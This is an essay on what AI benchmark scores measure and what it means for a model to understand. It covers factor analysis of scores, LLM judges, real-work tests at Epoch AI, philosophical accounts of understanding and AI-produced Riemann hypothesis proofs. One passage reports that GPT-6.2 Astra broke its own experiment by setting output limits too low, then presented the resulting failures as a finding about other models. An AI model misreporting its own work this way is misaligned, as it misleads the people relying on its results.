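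Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" changes the basic equation in two ways. It replaces f with a term that depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, so that a model's size can influence its abilities. It also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because scores level off near 100 per cent at the top and near the rate for random guessing at the bottom.

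In the basic model, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the largest factor accounted for 41 per cent and the next for 36 per cent. Kearns presents this change as the removal of a factor that stood in for size.

Kearns's other results point to a different explanation, because the S-shaped curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but without the size term split the variance almost identically, with 41 per cent for the largest factor and 37 per cent for the next. The three largest factors in the structured model also still vary with size, which accounts for 38 to 55 per cent of the variation in each.

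Adding size did improve two standard indices that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. Kearns also hid one task at a time and used the estimated abilities to predict the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. These results justify more work on the method, but they don't yet show that it finds real abilities.

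Factor models also assume that the systems tested represent some wider population, which is doubtful for language models. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly. Many models may also be near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly for this reason, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results.

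Even when factor analysis finds a clear factor, it doesn't show what the factor represents. If all the mathematics benchmarks load on one factor, it might be mathematical reasoning or familiarity with the way people write mathematics tests. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to decide between the two, as they would with Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test of anxiety.

### When a model does the measuring

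Benchmarks increasingly use a trained model as part of the measuring instrument. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used a language model to mark at least some of the answers. An obvious check is how closely the model's marks match those of human experts, but two instruments can be equally accurate on average without being interchangeable.

Two thermometers can have the same average error but give different answers about how much the temperature changed. Suppose the true temperature rises from 10 to 30 degrees. The first thermometer reads 12 and then 28, while the second reads 8 and then 32. Every reading is off by two degrees, so any measure of average error will rate the thermometers equally, but the first shows a rise of 16 degrees and the second a rise of 24.

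Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a requirement called measurement stability, which such a pair would fail. Leaving out some notation, it says that for any two versions of a trained model, $m_1$ and $m_2$, that are supposed to measure the same thing,

$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c)$$

for every observation o and every context c in which the meaning of the quantity stays the same. The versions might come from retraining on new data or from using different sensors. No test of a single model can establish stability, because stability is agreement between models.

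Žliobaitė trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors, then tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar average errors, estimated their own uncertainty about equally well, and got worse at a similar rate when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. By the usual standards, an engineer could have used either. But the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

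Žliobaitė's conclusion that the outputs can't count as measurements of temperature is too strong. The data include the true temperature, so we can check each model against it, and two poor thermometers with different faults still both measure temperature. The example also covers only one pair of models, with sensors that Žliobaitė chose for the demonstration. It does show that two equally accurate models can disagree.

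The warning matters more when there is no true value to check against. If two automatic judges of "reasoning" match human marks equally often but give higher scores to different kinds of answer, nobody can look up the correct amount of reasoning to see which is wrong. Žliobaitė recommends training several versions and comparing their outputs. Disagreement would reveal a problem, but agreement wouldn't prove the versions right, since they might share a fault.

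### Exams written for people

Benchmark makers often borrow respected tests. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 per cent of benchmarks used human exams or other existing sources. A test is valid for a particular use with a particular group of people, so a respected exam is not automatically valid as a benchmark for machine learning models.

An exam can be short because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. A written driving test has no questions on whether candidates can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, since practically everyone who takes it can. A computer program might answer every question about stopping distances correctly without being able to see a road. It would have earned its perfect score, but the examiner could not infer from that score, as they usually would with a person, that it has the other abilities needed to drive.

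The choice of questions can cause the same problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is little evidence of how a model will handle larger, more awkward ones. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different wordings. That is reasonable for people, but a small change of wording can alter a language model's answer. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, since old exams are widely available online.

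A low score can also mislead, because a model might give the right answer in the wrong format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, such as computer code. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries.

Exam results still have value. Kearns mentions that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and asks whether they have the ability that such a medal indicates in a person. The result shows that they can solve olympiad problems, which is impressive in itself. We know from experience that a teenager with a gold medal will also notice an impossible total on a restaurant bill, but researchers have to check which other abilities come with a high score in a model.

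### A comparison with real work

The most direct way to find out whether benchmark scores predict useful work is to give models real work to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, on tasks from its own work.

None of the models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, fell short. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* a few days earlier.

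In an earlier round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent on the work, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). They tied even though GPT-6 Astra had a small lead on the index, 169 to 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A single index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives slightly different overall scores for the same two models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had set a record on mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by overall score alone would have picked the weaker one. The two published scores for one of the models also differ by three points, which is a reason not to read much into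 a lead of two or three points.

The scores for the work also have weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart explain that in October each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, so one or two tasks can move the average a long way. If every task had equal weight, a model that scored 60 points below its rival on two tasks and matched it on the rest would finish about 11 points behind. Epoch AI's staff also set the standard, and other workplaces would set a different one. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it makes the average a poor estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work they can do.

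A score of 65 per cent means that the output met 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme. Some items are much easier than others, so the score doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Epoch AI would have sent back all the work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

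The index has some use in predicting how well a model will do a job. The models with freely downloadable weights struggled even on well-defined tasks in October, and the best of them was six or seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Benchmarks seem able to separate strong models from clearly weaker ones. But on this evidence, a small lead on an overall index is a poor guide to which of two leading models will do a particular job better.

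### Writing down what a score supports

In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) suggest publishing a benchmark with a short card stating its assumptions. They developed the card for tests of social abilities such as empathy and moral reasoning. It records how a theory defines the ability, which parts the test covers, how the tasks bring out those parts, and how to interpret the score.

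The idea draws on Michael Kane, who held that validity belongs to the argument from a score to a conclusion, not to the test itself. Kane divided this argument into separate inferences. Scoring goes from a model's responses to a number, generalisation from these questions to others of the same kind, and extrapolation from the test to behaviour elsewhere. Recht tested a generalisation with new photographs, and Epoch AI's comparison tested an extrapolation.

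"Theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel, shows why a card might help. Psychologists commonly distinguish understanding beliefs from understanding emotions. Most tests for language models use short stories in which a character believes something false, and ask what the character thinks. Researchers then sometimes treat a high score as evidence of social reasoning in general. A card for such a test might read like this:

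| Entry | False-belief test |
|---|---|
| Ability | Theory of mind, which includes understanding beliefs and understanding emotions |
| Part covered | Understanding beliefs, in particular false ones |
| Task | Read a short story and predict what a character believes |
| Score | Share of predictions that are correct |
| Supports | The model can usually follow characters' beliefs in stories of this kind |
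| Needs more evidence | The model notices when a user is upset, or uses what it infers about people to help them |

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues open with a case where such a gap could do harm. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorder Association withdrew its helpline chatbot, Tessa, after it gave people weight-loss advice. They don't mention any benchmark on which Tessa had done well, so the case doesn't show that a test misled anyone, but it illustrates what is at stake when an organisation decides whether a chatbot is fit for vulnerable people. A high score for "empathy" might reassure the organisation even if the test only checked whether the model could label a message as sad.

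People can fill in a card without accepting the same theory. If two laboratories defined empathy differently, a reader could see from their cards that their scores were not comparable. But the card relies on its author to be candid, and writing down an assumption doesn't test it. Someone still has to find out whether a model that labels sadness correctly also responds well to a sad person.

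## Deciding which sense of understanding is claimed

A Theory Trace Card for a test of "understanding" would be hard to fill in, because the first entry is a definition of the ability being tested. The computer scientist Keyon Vafa, quoted in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025), says there is "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for something to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main things people might mean by the word, without trying to create a consensus, and gives a procedure for checking a claim once somebody has chosen a meaning.

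### A system and a target

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, the thing the system supposedly understands. The claim "AI understands language" is vague about both. The system might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it. The target might be the meanings of words, or English syntax.

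Whether a claim of understanding is justified can depend on which system it is about. A student may solve logic problems with pencil and paper that they could not solve without them. Similarly, if a model solves geometry problems only when a person lays out the steps, its success is good evidence about the pair but weak evidence about the model alone. Outsiders may not know which system they have tested, because some products that look like a single model pass questions between several models and tools.

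The target of understanding matters just as much. A model that could correctly judge whether any English sentence is grammatical, but misused half the words, would understand English syntax but not vocabulary. The relevant sense of "understand" may also vary with the target, since understanding a programming language seems quite different from understanding a person.

### Two ways to predict a fall

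Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. It gives the correct answer to 83 per cent of the questions on a test. EQUATION calculates the distance from

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. EQUATION scores only 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance and LOOK-UP's measurements don't.

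Two imaginary scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it has the higher score, while Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does because it captures how distance depends on time. Repeating the test wouldn't settle their disagreement, because Dr Benchmark treats the score as at least part of what understanding is and Dr Decode treats it only as indirect evidence.

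Now suppose somebody asks about 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table. EQUATION computes ½ × 9.81 × 2.5² and returns 30.7 metres, which is about right for a steel ball. LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the original test had 100 questions and the examiners added 100 more about times missing from the table, LOOK-UP would still have 83 correct answers, which is 41.5 per cent of the total. EQUATION would still score 76 per cent if it did equally well on the new questions, so the ranking would reverse without either system changing.

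### Understanding as what a system can do

An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. This view has a long history. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use, and one extension of his idea is that people understand the word "bottle" if they can use it properly in different contexts. Some behaviourists identified mental states with tendencies to behave in certain ways. Turing proposed his imitation game as a test of intelligence, but it could also be turned into an ability-based definition of understanding.

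The best argument for this account is that it matches how we judge people. If a pupil can recite Newton's law of gravitation but regularly misapplies it, we say the pupil doesn't understand it. We probably wouldn't change our minds if a scan showed that the pupil's brain encoded the law.

Someone who holds an ability-based account can still disagree with Dr Benchmark. The philosopher James Woodward explains grasping how something works as being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. A table of past observations is little help with those. If understanding requires correct answers in new cases, EQUATION has the stronger claim to it, because it gives an answer for 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP gives none.

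An engineer could improve LOOK-UP by making it average the two nearest entries. If the table gives 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 for 3, it will give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, only about 1.2 metres too far. On an ability-based account, the improved LOOK-UP understands falling a little better than the original. That seems reasonable, since most philosophers think understanding comes in degrees.

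The main difficulty is deciding which ability the performance reveals. Suppose EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum very well. It might understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Testing whether it can predict the fall of a feather in a breeze would help decide between these, but any finite set of test results fits more than one description of the ability.

### The Chinese Room and the look-up machine

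Two thought experiments challenge the idea that behaviour could define understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside send in messages in Chinese. The person follows the instructions, which deal only with the shapes of the characters, and sends back replies so good that the people outside assume a Chinese speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program would have nothing that the person lacks. If he is right, no test of conversation can define understanding, because the room would pass without understanding Chinese.

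The best-known reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do all the work mentally, and would then be the whole system without understanding a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in the same head, which the person could not notice.

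Another reply is that symbols alone are not enough, but that the program could understand if it ran in a robot with cameras and limbs, which would connect its word for "strawberry" to strawberries. Searle thought this made no difference, since the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols. A more sceptical reply is that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about the room. A book that could handle any conversation would be unimaginably large, and picturing one person leafing through it may mislead us about what such a system would be like.

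In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that works by look-up alone. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into a test lasting, say, an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and sends the next line. The machine passes the test, but Block argued that it has no intelligence, and therefore that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

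Asking about a missing case, like the fall of 2.5 seconds, wouldn't expose Block's machine, because its table covers everything the judge could type in the time allowed. Someone defending an ability-based account can say that real conversational ability has no time limit, so the machine would fail after an hour. But Block can imagine a table long enough for a test of any fixed length.

A different objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need to cover 10<sup>60</sup> sequences of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. This objection supports using behaviour as evidence of understanding, because a real system that copes with a long and unpredictable conversation can't be retrieving the whole of it from a table. It doesn't make behaviour adequate as a definition, because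 a definition should give the right answer in imaginary cases too.

Block's argument is narrower than Searle's and therefore more persuasive. It leaves open whether a program with the right internal workings understands, whereas Searle denies that it does.

### Understanding as what a system contains

On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system represents or computes internally. EQUATION contains an explicit rule for how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only separate observations, so Dr Decode is right even if the two systems get identical scores. The account also matches the intuitive judgement about Block's machine.

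The account's main attraction is that internal structure can justify predictions about cases nobody has tried. Once we know that a system calculates ½gt², we can work out its answer for any number of seconds. The account can also explain why some understanding is deeper. On a view that comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's.

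But supporters of a model-based account have to decide which internal properties matter, and then find them in systems far less transparent than EQUATION. Researchers often infer these properties indirectly, from performance or correlations. A structure may also be present without affecting what the system does, like Newton's law in the brain of the pupil who misapplies it.

For that reason, some philosophers require both a good internal model and the ability to use it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to that thing, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of ideal scientific understanding. In particular, their internal models do little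 to unify different phenomena. A network might predict how apples fall in one way and how moons orbit in another, without representing the single law that governs both.

### Whether understanding has to be true

EQUATION's formula is, strictly speaking, false of anything that falls through air. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts against it. "Factivists" hold that the representations behind someone's understanding must be true. Their opponents point out that scientists constantly gain understanding from idealisations, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, even though nothing in the world fits them. Factivists reply that the false part of a helpful idealisation isn't what provides the understanding.

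Factivists and their opponents can come close to agreeing about EQUATION by changing what it is said to understand. A factivist can accept that EQUATION understands falling in a vacuum, which approximates how steel balls fall in air. An opponent can say that it understands falling in general, though imperfectly, and both would expect the same errors from it.

In a harder case, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. A factivist would say they did this without understanding the planets' motions. On a purely ability-based account, they understood the motions to some extent, but the theory would have been useless for sending a spacecraft to Mars. Similarly, a model that represents its target falsely may do well on a familiar test, so anyone who wants to rely on it in unfamiliar conditions has reason to care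 whether its representations are true.

### Adding a history or an experience

Some people think that a system with the right abilities or internal models understands only if those also have the right causal history. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number is arbitrary, but it refers to strawberries because the training pictures with that label were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind.

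The most interesting example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same state, but it has never met her. If we want to say that the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., we can explain the difference only by its history, not by its abilities or internal state.

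This is a good argument that history helps determine whom or what a system understands, but a weaker one that history determines how well it understands, because the therapist would presumably do just as good a job with Alex B.

Philosophers also disagree about which history is good enough. Some argue that language models can refer to strawberries because people who had encountered strawberries wrote the training text. Critics require the system to have its own senses or an intention to communicate. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin, and the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen thinks genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

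A causal requirement may even favour LOOK-UP. If its entries are measurements of real objects falling through air, it is directly connected to those falls and so perhaps has a narrow understanding of them. Nobody has specified where EQUATION's formula came from.

The last requirement is subjective experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it. The requirement is most plausible for understanding other people, since it may be impossible to understand someone's grief fully without knowing what grief is like. It is much less plausible for understanding falling objects, and it doesn't help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

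Experience is also the hardest requirement to check, because there is no accepted way to measure it. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. On this view, people may have to feel love to build a good internal model of it, but their understanding consists of the model.

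### Proving a theorem and understanding the proof

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved many famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could follow the arguments. Many of the proofs came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A certificate establishes that the theorem is proved, but not who, if anyone, understands the proof.

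The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They checked that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). None of these checks required knowing how the argument worked. The checking programs resemble the person in Searle's room, since they apply rules to symbols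 without error and nobody supposes that they understand prime numbers.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) predicted that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which would probably take years. This ability-based standard is useful because mathematicians can test one another on all three.

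In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own machine checks of the Lean proof had all finished without errors by 21 November. A day later, his draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. At that point he had excellent grounds for believing the theorem but only part of an explanation of why it was true.

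People can also believe a proof because somebody else understands it. In 2009 Aaronson and a colleague proposed a conjecture that rules out one kind of quantum speed-up, and an AI system proved it in 2026. Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof himself when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, but he gave two reasons to believe it: it had a Lean certificate, and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

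In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) had only a partial understanding of another result. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. He could outline the techniques the two proofs seemed to share and say how they probably got past one known barrier to such proofs, but he could not yet say how they got past another.

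Whether the AI systems themselves understand the proofs is a separate question. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, and in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thought that almost none of them were yet understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, it combined claims from across the paper into a reasonable answer. That exchange is modest evidence that Astra understood part of the argument, and more relevant evidence than the Lean certificate.

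De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should want more from a proof than formal correctness. Traditionally, mathematicians could grasp a proof's ideas and share them, and in principle anyone could check it without trusting anybody else. A proof of 17 million lines is too long for anyone to read that way. This is a good reason to want a better proof, but not to doubt the theorem, particularly since two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

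It seems clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but not yet well understood than to withhold the word "proof" until people understand it. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give less credit for generating proofs and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining them. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

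### The five steps

Chen and colleagues turn their distinctions into a five-step procedure for judging claims about understanding. Here is how it might apply to the claim that Claude understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

1. **Specify the system.** McBurnett quotes Alpöge's remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Alpöge contributed a good deal before then. The proof is therefore evidence about the pair, not about Claude alone.
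2. **Specify the target.** This could be the individual steps of the proof or the ideas that make it work. Suppose the claim is about the ideas.
3. **Choose the notion of understanding, and any requirements about history or experience.** Suppose it is the ability to explain the ideas to a number theorist and to say what would go wrong without each assumption, with no further requirements.
4. **Check that the evidence fits the notion and the scope of the claim.** The Lean certificate doesn't test these abilities. Claude was one of three AI systems that helped Rubinstein to write his guide, which is more relevant, but the guide is unfinished and Rubinstein worked on it too. Somebody should either collect better evidence or make a narrower claim.
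5. **State the conclusion.** Alpöge and Claude together produced a valid proof. Number theorists would have to question Claude at length to find out how well it understands the ideas.

The fourth step matters most. People often have to revise the first two steps when they reach it, because the easiest way to make a claim fit the evidence is to name a more specific system or target.

### Who gets to choose the sense

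Chen and colleagues allow for several legitimate senses of understanding and don't endorse any one account. A system may understand in one sense but not in another. They imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has evidence about its internal representations, another has benchmark scores, a third knows its training history, and a fourth has a theory about its experiences. Whose evidence should settle the question depends on what "understands" means, and the scientists will talk past one another unless they discuss that.

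This does resolve some disputes. If Dr Benchmark says that "understanding" means the score on that test, Dr Decode can agree that LOOK-UP wins in that sense and still prefer EQUATION. They then disagree only about whose sense should be called "understanding".

But the word can matter a great deal. A laboratory might define "understanding" as a quiz score and then tell customers that its model understands their contracts. The five steps wouldn't stop a company from doing the same with a therapy chatbot. The company could look at its evidence first, choose whichever sense the evidence supports, and advertise a chatbot that "understands anxiety" to patients who think this means it knows how they feel.

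Chen and colleagues do impose some limits. They assume that a good account of understanding should help explain what, if anything, is wrong with a look-up table, which counts against treating a raw test score as understanding. They also suggest matching the account to the purpose. Abilities may matter most for a tool, and internal models for a system that scientists want to learn from. For therapists, teachers and companions, history and experience may matter more. This advice is sensible, but the people involved can have different purposes, as when a company wants to sell a therapy chatbot and a patient wants help from it.

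They cite the argument over fairness in AI as a precedent. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Researchers then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. Defining the terms made the disagreement much clearer, but somebody still had to decide which kind of fairness courts should require.

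The best safeguard is to choose the sense of "understanding" before anyone collects the evidence, and to give the people who will rely on the claim a say in that choice. If patients need a chatbot that notices a crisis, the clinic should test whether it notices one, and the company should name that ability in its advertising. Searle and his critics would still disagree about whether any program could understand in the ordinary sense. The clinic can decide whether to use the chatbot without settling that question, as long as it doesn't tell patients that the chatbot knows how they feel.

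## Testing understanding through behaviour

A clinic that wants a chatbot to notice when a patient is in crisis needs a test that the chatbot can't pass without this ability, for example by reacting to a short list of alarming words and missing patients who use different ones. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil can perform well without competence by memorising last year's answers, or perform badly despite having it by misreading the instructions. On an ability-based account, understanding is a kind of competence, so a test of understanding has to separate competence from performance.

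In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which would have made no difference to a horse that could add, and found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know it. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a mathematical horse as a cautionary tale and argues that researchers can adapt methods for studying babies and animals to AI.

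### Early tests of language understanding

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" removed, where "it" refers to the tree. Changing "removed" to "repaired" makes "it" refer to the roof. Levesque hoped that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to in both sentences.

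By 2019, language models were getting about 90 per cent of the schemas right. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains the flaw in the test. Models train on huge amounts of text, in which people repair roofs far more often than they repair trees, so a model can choose the roof because the words tend to occur together. Knowing what people repair may be part of common sense, but a model that relied only on this association would fail in a story about a damaged artificial tree on a film set.

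GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, had a similar history. It appeared in 2018 and combined nine language tasks into one score. Models passed the human score within about a year, and did the same on GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE, by early 2021. One GLUE task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Tom McCoy and two colleagues showed that models trained on this task tended to predict that the second sentence followed whenever it reused words from the first. For example, they would predict that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

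These tests are now saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. We therefore can't determine from a high score on them whether today's models use the shortcuts that models used in 2019.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why an exam that works for people may not work for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. An examiner who knows the common mistakes needs only a few questions to rule them out.

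Stated formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). A piece of text might be a definition of a haiku or a poem that may or may not be one. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F<sub>h</sub> the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that, for every f in F<sub>h</sub>,

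$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

So anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the correct interpretation, provided their interpretation is in F<sub>h</sub>. A model's interpretation may fall outside F<sub>h</sub>. For example, a model might define a haiku correctly and then accept any short poem about a pond as one. No human thinks that way, so the keystone questions aren't designed to catch it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

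They show that keystones are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts in exactly the ways people can. A weaker condition would also be enough, namely that every misunderstanding a model might have makes it get at least one keystone question wrong. Anyone who uses an exam score to predict more than a model's answers to similar questions needs one of these conditions to hold.

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The team then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

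In the classification task, the model judged whether something was an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists determined whether a post showed a given bias. In the generation task, the model produced an example under constraints, such as writing about friendship and including dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

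The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. A model that guessed on the classification task would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there to make 1 correspond to guessing:

$$\text{classification rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
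|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28 per cent |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The rates for single models are less certain. Each model produced only one example per concept in the generation task, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 0.23 and GPT-4o's rate of 0.38 have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.09. The gap between them could easily be due to chance.

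A model might fail these tasks because its idea of the concept is consistent but wrong, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, the team asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. They doubled the rate of disagreement, again so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The average score over nine models was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But a low score doesn't show that a model has the concept right, because a model that always wrote and accepted haikus with eight syllables in the middle line would score 0.

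The last procedure is automated. A model that has correctly answered a question from the benchmark MMLU writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a slightly wrong answer to each. The same model then marks all these answers, and any mark that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to disagreement on 31 per cent of the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because each disagreement means that either the answer or the marking is wrong, and the procedure misses cases where the model wrongly approves its own bad answer.

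### How far to trust the potemkin rates

The strongest criticism is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes which people who understood the concepts wouldn't make, but they support this with examples rather than measurements. The lack of a human score matters most for the Reddit posts. Someone who can define "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people's motives are selfish, might still disagree with a panel of psychologists about whether a stranger shows it.

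Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that also required a model to classify several examples correctly. The models' performance on further examples was only modestly better, which suggests that the problem goes beyond memorised definitions.

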